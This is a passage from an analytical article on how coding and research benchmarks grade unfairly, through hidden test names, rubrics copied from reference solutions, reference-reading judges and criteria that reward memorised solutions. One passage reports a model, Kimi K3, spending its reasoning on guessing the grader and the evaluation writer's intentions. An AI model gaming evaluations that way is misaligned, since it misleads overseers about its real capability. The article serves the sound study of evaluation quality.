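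OpenAI attributes such mismatches to the use of material that people wrote to collaborate with each other rather than to test a solver. It withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

OpenAI has an interest in these results, because unfair tests lower its own models' scores. The reviewers worked independently of one another, which reduces the risk of individual mistakes, but the company still chose the categories and decided what counted as broken. Evidence from someone else who used a different method is therefore useful.

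### Measuring the effect of hidden names

Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, used a program instead of human reviewers to find test requirements that the task description doesn't state and a solver couldn't infer. The program lists the names, file paths and fixed strings that each test's code depends on, then classifies them. On held-out examples, 89.2% of the problems it reported were real, and it found 92.9% of the real problems.

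Ding applied the program to SWE-Milestone, a benchmark in which AI agents take a software project through successive stages of development, or milestones. The benchmark has 98 graded milestones from seven projects, and 68 of them are in Go, Rust or Java, according to *MemTrace* (2026), a paper on memory for coding agents. Code in these languages must be compiled before the tests can run. A test that refers to a missing function will normally stop the compilation, which also prevents other tests compiled with it from running. The effect is similar to the failed import in pylint-4551.

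Ding found that 25 of the 98 milestones have at least one test that depends on a name or path the description doesn't state and a solver couldn't infer. To measure the effect, Ding compared build units, the groups of code that compile together, across 35 published runs of the benchmark. Units with a hidden name or path failed in 80.6% of runs, while comparable units without one failed in 48.4%.

Hidden names may not explain all of this large difference. Code that introduces new names usually adds new features, which could be harder to write than changes to existing ones. Comparing similar units reduces this problem but may not remove it.

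In another experiment, Ding took the reference solution and withheld a single hidden name from it. In 126 of 128 cases, the tests for that unit no longer compiled. Task difficulty can't explain these failures, because the reference solution was already known to work. Missing one arbitrary name is therefore almost always enough to fail a unit, however good the rest of the work is.

The units with hidden names still passed in 19.4% of runs, even though agents supposedly couldn't infer the names. Some of the program's reports are probably wrong, since about one in ten was wrong in the check. Agents may also guess a name correctly or remember it from the original project. Ding doesn't separate these explanations in the abstract, but concludes that the affected tests favour agents that reproduce the original project's names.

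Ding also examined four other benchmarks and found that the problem seems to depend on how the task descriptions were written. Where the descriptions were release notes or summaries by a language model, a third or more of the tasks were affected. Release notes tell users what has changed in a program, and users rarely need to know the names of its internal functions. Almost no tasks were affected where someone had screened them or written them to fit their tests.

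This last finding is more encouraging than OpenAI's experience with SWE-bench Verified, which reviewers had also screened. Both results can be right, partly because they measure different things. Ding's program looks for names, paths and fixed text, while OpenAI's reviewers also counted missing features. The tests in sympy-18199 call a function that already exists and could contain no hidden names, yet they require work that isn't described in the question. Screening may therefore be better at removing hidden names than hidden features, although it misses some names too, as in pylint-4551.

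How much credit an agent loses because of a hidden name also depends on the scoring rule. Under an all-or-nothing rule like SWE-bench's, an agent that doesn't use the name fails the whole item. If a benchmark gave credit for each test passed, the agent would lose credit only for the tests that depend on the name, provided that the others could still run.

The fault may not matter much to someone who only wants to know which agent is best. When Ding removed the affected tests from SWE-Milestone, scores within individual projects changed, but the overall ranking held up, as one would expect if hidden names lowered most agents' scores by about the same number of points. But OpenAI also uses coding benchmarks to help decide whether a model is safe to release. For that decision, it needs to know how much the model can do, which it can't learn from a correct ranking alone.

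## How solution details enter written rubrics and judges' decisions

A language model grading with a written rubric could accept a different function name as harmless, which a program that runs hidden tests can't do. But many rubric writers take their criteria from a single reference solution, and some judges also read that solution while they grade. Either practice can make an answer lose marks for a choice that the question left open.

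### Turning a reference answer into criteria

Gunjal and colleagues published the prompts they used to produce rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. Each prompt gives a language model the question and a reference answer, described as "the ideal answer". The model must write 7 to 20 criteria and mark the most important as essential. An answer that misses an essential criterion counts as invalid.

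Both prompts end with a caution that the reference is "not necessarily exhaustive" and should serve only as guidance. This allows for good answers that contain more than the reference, but not for those that contain something else instead, and neither prompt includes an instruction to look for them.

The instruction to make every criterion self-contained, so that a non-expert can apply it without looking anything up, probably also adds to the problem. The easiest way to write such a criterion is to copy the reference's own choice into it. In the bicarbonate rubric, one criterion gives credit for explaining that doctors should correct only part of the acidity at first, which any careful doctor could do. Another requires a dose of about 150 milliequivalents. A non-expert can easily check that number but couldn't judge whether 260 would also be cautious.

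Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning the criteria into a score. One adds up fixed weights: 1 for an essential criterion, 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake, 0.7 for an important criterion and 0.3 for an optional one. The weights in the seven-criterion bicarbonate rubric add up to 5.3, so an answer that recommended a dose of 260 and met all the other criteria would score 4.3, or 81% of the maximum. In the other method, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10, which leaves more room for leniency about a different dose. Models trained with the second method did better overall, but the experiment doesn't show whether this leniency was the reason.

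A short reference answer has fewer details that can enter the rubric. One of the science questions asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and the reference is a single sentence giving ethanol as the answer. The rubric again has seven criteria, but only the choice of ethanol has to come from the reference, and ethanol is the only correct choice. The other criteria cover general chemistry or topics mentioned in the question.

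A reference answer can also be used to filter grading criteria. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train models on long-form tasks such as revising scientific papers. A model proposes a few yes-or-no criteria for each question, and Xu and colleagues check that the reference answer meets all of them. This check removes criteria that contradict the reference, but it can't remove a criterion that only the reference meets, for the same reason that running the gold patch doesn't reveal an unfair test.

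Their training method limits the damage from such a criterion. It generates a group of answers to each question and rejects the whole group if even one criterion is met by too few answers. If a criterion required a detail that no model could infer, the method would keep rejecting the groups, and the model would learn nothing from that question. In an evaluation, the same criterion would lower the model's score.

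### Research goals and rubrics taken from papers

To build ResearchPlanGen, a dataset of research-planning tasks, Goel and colleagues had a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, read papers and describe up to three "insights" from each, meaning novel ways of reasoning about the problem or solving it. For each insight, the model wrote a research goal describing the situation in which the researchers needed it, along with criteria that were each meant to test a feature any valid plan must have.

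It is hard for a rubric item to capture a paper's novel insight and also describe a feature every valid plan must have. Other competent researchers would include any necessary feature, but without the novel insight they would probably have approached the goal differently. A model that has just read the paper may easily treat the requirements of the paper's own plan as requirements for any plan.

The model then writes a reference solution with access to both the paper and the criteria. Claude 4 Sonnet, which chooses between candidates, checks the goal and criteria against a set of quality rules and grades the reference solution as if it were a submitted plan. A low grade could reveal confused or contradictory criteria, but a high grade is weak evidence that the criteria are fair, because the solution was written to fit them.

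Goel and colleagues print one item in full. Its goal is to design a system that improves the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools better. The system must be automatic, handle many tools, and keep revising the documentation using feedback from models' use of the tools. Five of the ten criteria largely repeat these requirements. This creates the opposite weakness, because a plan can earn such points by paraphrasing the requirements, as Wang and colleagues warn in *PaperGym*. Goel and colleagues describe the other five criteria as unstated but important. The table shows how a good plan might fail some of them.

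| Unstated criterion, shortened | Could a good plan fail it? |
|---|---|
| Learns by trial and error, imitating how people learn to use tools | Yes, it could study records of models using the tools for real customers |
| Has a mechanism for exploring varied uses | Yes, if those records already cover varied uses |
| Prevents overfitting by comparing successive versions of the documentation to decide when to stop | Yes, it could stop when success on separate test tasks levels off |
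| Handles complex parameters and sources of error | Probably not, because useful documentation has to cover these |
| Works with different language models | Perhaps, although the goal refers to language models in general |

A plan that used customer records and separate test tasks would fail the criteria on trial and error, exploration and stopping, and would score at most 7 out of 10. Yet its stopping rule is arguably better than the rubric's, because success on new tasks directly measures overfitting, which here means writing documentation that suits only the cases tried so far.

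Human review gives some reassurance. In a 225-hour study, machine-learning experts approved 84% of the criteria they reviewed, after considering whether each was a necessary requirement or an essential feature for the goal. If the rejected 16% were spread evenly, a rubric of ten criteria would contain one or two of them. Some approved criteria may also be too narrow, because an expert can approve a specific stopping rule on the grounds that the plan needs one, without considering others that would work. The experts reviewed only the machine-learning goals, so the 84% figure may not apply to the medical papers or the preprints from other fields.

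Goel and colleagues accept imperfect scores as long as they move training in the right direction. That is reasonable for training, because a model can improve on average despite some bad criteria. But they also use the rubrics to compare finished models, and criteria that favour particular methods do more harm to a comparison than to training.

### Criteria that follow one line of reasoning

Scientists, rather than a language model, wrote the rubrics for the research problems in *FrontierScience*. Wang and colleagues wanted to grade intermediate reasoning as well as the final answer, partly to see where models go wrong. Under their guidelines, conditions should be specific, for example "Writes the following equation X". A judge can easily check for an equation, but a solver who reaches the same result by another derivation may never write it.

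One chemistry problem is about a plastic that conducts electricity. Chemists first make a soluble version, then convert it using a weak base (triethylamine) and a mild oxidant. The question asks how the conversion can work under such mild conditions. The rubric gives one point for proposing that the base and the oxidant form a charge-transfer complex, a loose pairing in which one molecule partly donates an electron to the other. It gives another point for describing how this complex starts the reaction.

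The rubric itself describes this mechanism as "proposed." A chemist might instead suggest that the base removes a few protons at a time and that the oxidant drives the reaction forward by using up the product of that step. Experiments might rule this out, but the question includes no measurements that would let a solver choose between the two. An answer that gives the second explanation would probably lose both points and so score at most 8.

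An answer that gives the other mechanism could still pass, because the pass mark is seven out of ten. A pass mark below the maximum can make up for a little unfairness in the rubric, but the points lost to that unfairness leave less room for real mistakes. An answer with the expected mechanism can lose three points elsewhere and still pass, while an answer with the other mechanism can lose only one.

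Another problem is harder to pass without the expected details. Solvers must explain how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel-containing dye affects its properties, and what method of synthesis makes the changes possible. One criterion gives a point for describing a process that uses sulfur compounds called thiolates. Four other one-point criteria concern forms of the molecule with 16 or 17 π electrons, the electrons shared around its ring. The electron count is part of the question, but neither thiolates nor those numbers appear in it.

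The sample response in Wang and colleagues' paper discusses 20 or 22 π electrons instead. The rubric gives half a point on each of those four criteria for a more general treatment of the topic. An answer that earned all four half points but nothing for the thiolate process could therefore score exactly seven if it lost no other points.

A solver can't work out which published method the writer had in mind, and the guidelines tell problem writers to test problem solving rather than search or knowledge of recent work. The question does refer to "the synthetic methodology", which suggests a particular method that specialists might recognise, and naming it is a fair test of knowledge if no other method can make these changes.

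As with the British institute's template, the judge can't correct a narrow criterion. It must treat the rubric as the gold standard even if it assesses the answer as right and the rubric as wrong. This rule keeps grading consistent and prevents the judge from dropping a sound criterion because a wrong answer is persuasive. Wang and colleagues report that the judge's marks didn't differ meaningfully from those of people using the same rubric. This comparison shows that the judge applies the criteria much as people do, but it doesn't test whether the criteria are sound.

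The expert reviews should have caught some overly narrow criteria, but writers also tested their problems on OpenAI's models and discarded or substantially changed any on which a model scored highly. Overly narrow criteria lower scores, so problems that had them were more likely to be kept. Wang and colleagues warn that this selection could bias the results against OpenAI's models, but they don't estimate its effect on rubric quality.

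### Rubrics written without seeing the solution

Hiding the reference solution from the rubric writer is an obvious way to keep its details out of the criteria. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) did this for all 500 items in SWE-bench Verified in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*. An AI agent explored each project as it stood before the repair and wrote a rubric, typically with about ten weighted criteria. The agent's instructions included repeated warnings against criteria that only one implementation could meet. The only information it received about the original repair was a suggested number of criteria, which depended on how many lines the repair had changed.

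A second model then used the rubrics to grade 7,291 repairs that 15 coding systems had submitted to the benchmark. It had the question, the criteria and the code changes, but couldn't run anything. Gerek and colleagues compared pairs of repairs for the same item, one that passed the hidden tests and one that failed them. The passing repair scored higher about 83% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected if scores were unrelated to the tests.

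In django-16667, where the hidden test requires "0-0-0", the rubric was fairer to the submitted repairs than the test was. Thirteen of the fifteen systems made the short repair that follows the existing code. Nine of those changed only the relevant file and got full marks from the rubric, yet none of the fifteen passed the tests. But two of the rubric's criteria were also narrow. They required the joined numbers that the existing code returns for other bad dates, so the original repair scored only 0.77 out of 1. Those criteria have some basis in the existing code, but the maintainers accepted a different value.

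In another item, django-14122, the rubric prescribed the original repair's method even though the agent hadn't seen that repair. The issue is that Django includes a model's default sort fields when it groups database rows. The original repair checks an internal variable, `_meta_ordering`, to tell whether a sort order is the default. Two criteria, worth 6 of the rubric's 24 points, describe this approach, and one names the variable.

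One system's repair took a different approach and scored 0.08, compared with 0.96 for the original. It deserved to lose some marks because it also stopped grouping by sort fields that a user had explicitly requested, a fault the hidden tests missed. But Gerek and colleagues acknowledge that the two criteria describe the original's mechanism rather than a requirement, and that the judge could reasonably have given credit for three others. Without those two criteria, and with credit for the other three, the repair would have scored 0.5.

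Gerek and colleagues checked whether the rubrics favoured the original solutions more generally. They grouped the repairs that passed the tests by how many of the original's short code sequences each contained, ignoring most differences in names and constants. Repairs with at least half of those sequences scored 0.87 on average, while the rest scored 0.78. The gap was widest for criteria about which parts of the code a repair should change, where the averages were 0.79 and 0.68.

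Gerek and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign of overspecified criteria. Some of the gap could instead reflect real differences in quality, because the tests sometimes pass a flawed repair, as they did in django-14122. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many criteria are unfair, but it suggests that hiding the solution and warning the rubric writer didn't fully solve the problem.

The agent may have worked out the original method from the code, especially where the existing code suggests an obvious fix. Or it may have remembered the method, since its model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was trained after all 500 items became public. Gerek and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations. The hidden tests could also have influenced the rubrics, because Gerek and colleagues refined the agent's instructions with an automated search that rewarded versions whose rubrics agreed with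 test results on a set of coding tasks. If solutions that made the same choices as the original were more likely to pass those tests, the search could have selected instructions that led the agent to write rubrics favouring those choices.

Scores also depend partly on chance. When the agent wrote a new rubric for the same item, a repair's score changed by 0.11 on average, slightly more than the gap between similar and dissimilar repairs. The new rubric might leave out a narrow criterion from the first, or add a different one.

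### Judges that read the reference solution

Some evaluations give the judge no criteria and ask it to compare the answer directly with the reference. Gunjal and colleagues tested a prompt of this kind, which asks the judge to mark the answer from 1 to 10 using the reference as a benchmark. With such a prompt, any difference from the reference could affect the mark. A judge comparing the 8-week exercise plan with the published trial might deduct marks for the shorter period, the missing wristbands, or both, and the number alone wouldn't show which.

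Even so, judges have good reason to use a reference. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, measured what happens without one on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded all the answers three times, with whatever official answers and marking criteria the exam boards had published. They also graded an empty answer sheet, which always scored zero, and a sheet of official answers, which averaged 99%.

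With this guidance, the choice of judge hardly affected the scores. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. More expensive judge models gave much the same scores as cheaper ones.

Lin then removed parts of the guidance for 12 of the questions. Removing the marking criteria but keeping the official answers made almost no difference. Agreement between judges was 0.88 before and 0.89 after, on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable. When Lin removed the official answers too, agreement fell to 0.63 and the average score rose by about 7 percentage points. Lin concludes that nearly all of these rubrics' effect comes from the official answer.

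The effect of removing the official answer depended on whether the judges could solve the question themselves. They could solve a mathematics question and one of the civics questions, and on those they still separated better answers from worse ones. On questions where they had nothing else to check against, the spread between answers shrank to about a third of its earlier size. Judges that used more reasoning effort also stayed closer to the original marks, as one would expect if they now had to work out the answers.

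The experiment was small. Only nine of the 12 questions had a published answer to remove, and the comparison of spreads used five questions. But Gunjal and colleagues found a similar benefit in medicine when they trained the same small model with different kinds of grading and tested each version on 1,000 health conversations, using rubrics written by physicians.

| What the judge used during training | Score of the trained model |
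|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference | 32.0% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference | 35.9% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

The reference improved the results both when the judge read it and when the rubric writer did. Some of the benefit may come from making up for a weak rubric writer. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these rubrics. When GPT-4o wrote rubrics without references, the trained model reached 34.2%, most of the way to 35.9%.

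Gunjal and colleagues also found that rubrics made from references helped judges recognise the better of two answers. But each pair consisted of a clinician-approved response and a deliberately worsened version of it. No pair contained two correct answers that reflected different choices, so the test couldn't detect a bias towards the reference.

Lin's experiment has a related limit because it mainly measures agreement among judges. If every judge compares the 8-week plan with the 12-week trial, they may all agree on an undeserved deduction, and Lin had no human markers to catch this error. Exam questions also tend to have fewer acceptable answers than research-planning tasks, so judges who stick closely to the official answer are less often unfair on exams.

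Editing the rubric may not be enough if the reference has as much influence on open-ended tasks. Even if the makers of the exercise item deleted the criterion that requires 12 weeks, a judge that sees the trial report might still treat 12 weeks as the right answer. Lin's results make this plausible but don't test it.

For mathematical proofs, by contrast, Ma and colleagues found that a marking scheme helped o3 more than a reference proof did. One likely reason is that a theorem can have many valid proofs, so a single proof doesn't show everything that deserves credit. A judge can credit a different proof only if it is allowed to depart from the reference, as Ma and colleagues' human graders were, and is skilled enough to recognise that the other proof works. Lin's results suggest that judges often lack that skill on questions they can't solve themselves.

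## The opposite fault: criteria that repeat the question

A *question-restating criterion* is one that an answer can meet by repeating the question. In Goel and colleagues' tool-documentation item, for example, both the research goal and one of the criteria call for a fully automated system. A plan might earn that point by including the phrase "a fully automated system" without explaining how the system would run without people.

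A criterion can be sound even if its subject appears in the question. The exercise question limits the study to 200 people, so a plan that enrols 500 should lose the point for size. Stated requirements can also be hard to meet, as He and colleagues' repair tasks showed. But their tests ran the code, so it couldn't pass by describing the right behaviour. A judge reading a research plan is easier to satisfy. Goel and colleagues tell their grader not to accept a plan's claim to handle something unless the plan does handle it. Even so, the human experts in their study were generally lenient, and counted criteria as met when a plan had addressed them imperfectly.

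The word "leakage" is confusing here because people use it for both faults. In *PaperGym*, Wang and colleagues use "criterion leakage" to mean that a reader can infer a criterion from the question. Elsewhere, "leakage" can mean that details of the solution have entered the criteria, or the question, where the model can read them. A low leakage figure for one of these faults is no evidence about the others.

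### Counting the criteria a reader could infer

Wang and colleagues think that criteria that restate the question are common because rubric writers often take both from the same parts of a paper. PaperGym is meant to prevent this by drawing the question and the reference answer from separate parts.

To measure the result, they gave a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each question with its criteria and asked whether each criterion could be "directly inferred from the question alone". The model answered yes for 3.7% of the criteria in PaperGym's main dataset. The rate was 11.9% for HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 17.4% for the science part of RubricHub, and 19.2% for ResearchQA, which tests scholarly question answering. Two parts of Goel and colleagues' ResearchPlanGen had the highest rates, at 31.3% and 34.1%.

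The procedure is cheap but crude. One model judges a whole rubric in a single call and answers only "Yes" or "No" for each criterion, so nobody can check its reasons. No second model or human confirms the verdicts. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also wrote PaperGym's criteria, so it was partly assessing its own work.

The prompt doesn't define "directly inferred" either. The exercise question doesn't mention a control group, but any trial designer would include one. For a criterion that requires a control group, a strict judge would answer "No" because the question doesn't state it, and a looser judge would answer "Yes" because the question makes it obvious. These weaknesses probably can't explain a gap as large as the one between 3.7% and 34.1%, but they could matter for smaller differences.

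PaperGym's low rate is probably also partly due to how Wang and colleagues chose the final criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote ten criteria from the question alone and ten more from the question and the reference answer. It then removed duplicates, ranked the rest by their importance to the reference answer, and kept the top ten. The ranking instructions put the paper's core novelty and critical technical steps first. This favours criteria that a reader couldn't get from the question, but also the original researchers' choices.

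### Why a low rate doesn't make a rubric fair

A criterion that a reader can't infer from the question may test good reasoning, or it may require a fact found only in the reference solution. Wang and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish between the two. The exercise trial shows the problem, because each of its three solution-only facts has a fairer counterpart.

| Subject | Criterion that tests reasoning | Criterion that demands the trial's choice |
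|---|---|---|
| Colleagues copying each other's habits | Limits the effect of copying | Randomises whole departments |
| Length of the study | Justifies the time allowed for blood pressure to change | Measures at 12 weeks |
| Whether people exercised | Checks participation in some way | Uses a step-counting wristband |

The exercise question mentions none of these six requirements, so a judge could reasonably answer "No" to all of them. A rubric made from the middle column and one made from the last column would then both have an inferable rate of zero. But a plan that recruits from many offices so that few participants know each other, gives a good reason for measuring at 8 weeks, and keeps an attendance register would get full marks from the first rubric and none from the second.

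The rate can improve even as a rubric gets worse. Of the six criteria in the original exercise rubric, only the limit of 200 people comes straight from the question, which gives a rate of about 17%. If the item's makers replaced that criterion with "recruits from a single company", a detail taken from the trial, the rate would fall to zero, but a fair criterion would have been replaced by a fact found only in the solution.

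Wang and colleagues' instructions for PaperGym-Design, one of their test sets, come close to calling for solution-only facts. Each question describes a new method and asks for an experiment to test it. The model that writes the question must keep readers from predicting which datasets, measures or comparison methods the original researchers used. The model that writes the criteria must then choose design elements whose necessity "cannot be guessed without knowing the reference solution". If the model follows that instruction, an expert who hasn't seen the paper won't know that a good answer needs those elements.

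The instruction has a sensible purpose. Almost every plan would meet a criterion such as "includes baseline comparisons", so that criterion wouldn't separate strong plans from ordinary ones. The instructions also tell the model to avoid trivial details of the reference solution, but a choice can be central to a paper and still be only one of several good options.

The dataset that Wang and colleagues released contains both sorts of criterion. One item concerns machine translation systems, which become less accurate towards the end of a sentence. The question is how much of the decline comes from earlier mistakes causing later ones. One criterion requires the experimenter to feed the system the correct earlier words instead of its own output. A good researcher could work out this step, because it removes the effect of earlier mistakes.

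Another item asks for a way to combine photographs with different focal depths into one sharp image. One of its criteria requires two independent networks, one to refine the areas near the boundary between sharp and blurred regions and one for the areas far from it. A solver could reasonably train a single network that gives extra weight to the boundary, but would fail this criterion.

Sorting such criteria takes some knowledge of the field. One question on turbulence is about removing some of the waves that make up a simulated flow, and a criterion requires a "symmetry-preserving Galerkin projector". Much of this criterion follows from the mathematics, although it sounds like one team's preference. A solver has to remove the waves in matched pairs, because otherwise the fluid's velocity would no longer be a real number. A solver might still describe the operation in other words.

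In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the top scores on PaperGym's two test sets were 36.6% on the set about new methods (GPT-5.1) and 39.6% on PaperGym-Design (Claude Sonnet 5). Both models scored 60% or more on the machine-learning part of ResearchPlanGen. PaperGym scores may be lower because there are fewer easy points, the problems are harder, or answers need more facts found only in the reference solutions. We can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributes.

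### Rubrics written from the instruction alone

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice in *RubricBench*. They collected 1,147 instructions to chatbots, each with two responses and a record of which one people preferred. Experts then wrote a rubric for each instruction without seeing either response. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria they agreed on. Most rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria, and every criterion must be based on the instruction.

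Many of these criteria would count as leakage under Wang and colleagues' definition, because they repeat explicit demands. Others cover what a request implies, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people. The experts may include details that are stated or settled by convention, but they have no reference solution from which to copy details the request leaves open.

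This protects against solution-only facts, but the annotator loses what they could have learned from a worked solution. Someone who has read a difficult proof or a completed trial may know about a pitfall that other experts would miss. Without the solution, an annotator has to know the subject well enough to spot that pitfall. Zhang and colleagues' method therefore suits everyday requests better than research problems that the rubric writer can't solve.

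Expert rubrics made a large difference to automated judges. The table shows how often three of the seven models Zhang and colleagues tested chose the response people preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Rubric written by the judge | Rubric written by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The gap between a model's own rubrics and the experts' ranged from 22.1 to 28.3 percentage points across all seven models, and was 27.1 for DeepSeek-v3.2. Sampling more model-written rubrics hardly helped. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy was 48.0% with four rubrics and 46.8% with 32.

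Both kinds of rubric came from the instruction alone, so access to a solution can't explain the gap. But Zhang and colleagues chose many of the pairs to mislead judges, such as pairs where the worse response was longer or better formatted. This is why some judges did worse than chance without a rubric. The gap might be smaller on ordinary responses.

Model-written criteria can also be arbitrary when there is no solution to copy. One user asked for Java code to convert every possible SQL database query into a query for MongoDB, another database system. The experts' rubric required the response to admit that handling every case was unrealistic and to say which cases it covered. The model's rubric required particular software libraries that the user hadn't requested. Using the model's rubric, the judge rejected an honest partial solution and accepted a response that falsely claimed to handle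 everything. As in Gerek and colleagues' work, hiding the reference solution from the rubric writer didn't prevent narrow criteria.

Experts can be too strict as well. Another user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric requires the response to ask for the missing information and not to calculate with a guessed rate. A response would therefore fail if it gave an example at 3%, clearly labelled the rate as an assumption and then asked for the real one. Many users would probably find that more helpful than a question alone.

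### Moving solution details into the question

When a hidden test requires a detail that the question leaves open, the item's makers can also add that detail to the question. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) did this throughout *SWE-Bench Pro*. People rewrote each bug report or feature request as a clear problem statement, then added a list of requirements based on the gold patch and the tests. If a test checks for an exact error message, for example, the requirements include that message. When a repair creates or changes functions that other code can call, a third part, the interface, lists their names, locations, inputs and outputs.

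These additions address the faults in several SWE-bench items. An interface section would have shown solvers that they needed to write *get_annotation*, and a requirements section would have included the wording of scikit-learn's warning.

Deng and colleagues print a complete item from Open Library, a project to create a web page for every published book. The problem statement asks for Google Books as a backup when an Amazon search fails. The requirements add that the program should use this backup only if the request has two settings switched on. The problem statement leaves that detail open, so it would be unfair to test it without stating it.

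The interface goes much further, listing four functions and two classes (reusable units of code). One function fetches a record from Google Books, another converts it to Open Library's format, and a third stores it for import. Deng and colleagues maintain that the requirements "don't leak solutions", and they do contain no code. But the interface shows how the original programmer divided up the work, so the solver no longer has to decide that.

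To measure the effect of the additions, Deng and colleagues ran two models with and without them in September 2025.

| Model | With requirements and interface | Problem statement only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

Both models lost about two thirds of their successes. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions when solvers have more freedom. That must be part of the reason, because nobody can reliably guess the names the tests call. But the shorter question also gives the solver less help with the design, so more of the solutions may really be wrong. To separate the two effects, programmers could review the failed solutions, or someone could run a third version in which the solver gets only the names it needs.

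The additions didn't make SWE-Bench Pro reliable, since OpenAI later audited it and judged about 30% of its items to be broken. Some requirements sections omit details that the tests enforce, while others contain far more than the tests need. The second problem was called "requirements inflation" in an informal audit of 100 randomly chosen items. In one item, the tests cover the main function but not the extra implementation details in the requirements. Those details make the task easier without making the grading fairer.

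### The price of a fairer question

Moving a tested fact into the question makes the grading fairer and the item easier to pass, though how much easier depends on the fact. Telling solvers to put a function called *get_annotation* in *utils.py* would leave them nearly all the work of repairing the diagrams. In sympy-18199, adding a sentence about composite moduli would give solvers more work, but they would know what the tests required.

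Specifying a choice in the question does more harm when the item should measure the solver's ability to make that choice. Suppose the exercise question told the solver to randomise whole departments, measure at 12 weeks and use step-counting wristbands. No sound plan would then lose marks for choosing differently, because the question would no longer leave those choices open. But the three criteria would now repeat the question. Together with the limit of 200 people, they would let any plan that copied the instructions earn six of the ten points. The item would therefore measure much less of the solver's ability to design a study.

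A solver could also get the missing facts through conversation. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) takes 75 coding tasks with detailed instructions, 25 of them from SWE-Bench Pro, and gives the requirements to a simulated user. The user introduces the task to the coding agent, and the work continues over several exchanges, which is closer to ordinary programming. But the final tests still require the original interface, so the grading is fair only if the simulated user reveals every open detail that the tests enforce, or would reveal it to an agent that asked a sensible question.

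## Why such criteria reward memory

If the question omits a tested detail and the solver has nobody to ask, the solver has to get the detail some other way. One way is to remember the original solution, so an overspecified criterion can turn part of a score into a measure of memory. The argument has four steps:

1. The criterion demands a detail that the question leaves open.
2. A solver can supply the detail only by guessing it, by sharing the habits of whoever wrote the solution, by looking the solution up, or by recalling it from training.
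3. Models differ in how much of the solution they recall.
4. Differences in score therefore partly measure how much of the solution each model has seen.

By definition, every overspecified criterion requires a detail that the task leaves open. Experiments are needed to determine how models get that detail and whether they differ in what they recall.

### Where the missing detail can come from

*ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in TLA+, a language engineers use to describe how a system should behave so that a program can check the design for errors. The model writes a specification from an English description. A checking program then looks for certain definitions by name, and the answer fails if any are missing. In 78 of the 111 tasks, the description omits at least one required name.

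One task describes a barrier, a point where each process in a program must wait for all the others. The checker looks for definitions called *TypeOK* and *BarrierProperty*, but neither name appears in the description. Bisharat and colleagues replaced the names in each task with random strings, so that *TypeOK* became *Octvcq*, a name a model could not produce from habit or memory.

On the 78 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 11.3% of the time with the original names and never with the random ones. GPT-5's pass rate fell from 2.3% to zero. On the 33 tasks whose descriptions state every required name, Opus 4.8's pass rate fell only from 68.5% to 61.2%, which could be chance. Blind guessing therefore almost never produces an arbitrary name.

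But the 11.3% doesn't have to come from memory. Of the 333 hidden names in these tasks, 77 follow TLA+ conventions, including *TypeOK*. A model that had read other people's specifications would probably use *TypeOK* without having seen this specification. Someone describing a barrier might also choose the name *BarrierProperty*. Shared habits alone can make a criterion almost harmless, as in the four overspecified tasks that, Aggarwal and Hu found, nearly all the top coding systems passed.

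A model can also try to guess what the evaluation's author had in mind. The biology company LatchBio collected 2,544 attempts at its benchmarks by the model Kimi K3. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that the model spent a lot of its reasoning on a supposed reference solution and on the writer's intentions, and mentioned a "grader" even when there wasn't one. A model that guessed well would get more hidden details right without having seen any solutions. Its extra points would reflect skill at predicting evaluation writers, rather than memory or the ability the evaluation should measure.

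### How much memory can add to a score

A simple formula gives the chance of passing an item that demands one hidden detail:

P(pass) = s[m + (1 − m)g]

Here *s* is the chance that the answer is correct apart from the hidden detail, *m* is the chance that the model recalls the detail, and *g* is the chance that it gets the detail some other way when it doesn't recall it. The bracketed term is the total chance of getting the detail.

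Suppose two models are equally capable, with *s* at 0.8 and *g* at 0.1, but one recalls 60% of the hidden details and the other recalls 10%. Suppose also that 23% of the items require such a detail, which is a realistic share judging by the audits of SWE-Bench Pro.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recalling the detail | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Pass rate on items with a hidden detail | 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 51.2% | 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 15.2% |
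| Pass rate on all other items | 80% | 80% |
| Total score | 73.4% | 65.1% |

The gap is 8.3 points, although neither model is better at the work. For comparison, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 6 points in the six months before OpenAI's audit. The recall rates are invented, so the example shows only that a gap of this size is possible.

The gap is the product of the share of affected items (0.23), *s* (0.8), 1 − *g* (0.9) and the difference in recall (0.5). It disappears if nearly everyone would produce the detail anyway, or if the models recall the same amount. When recall is equal, the criteria lower both scores by the same amount and don't change the ranking, as seems to have happened in Ding's study.

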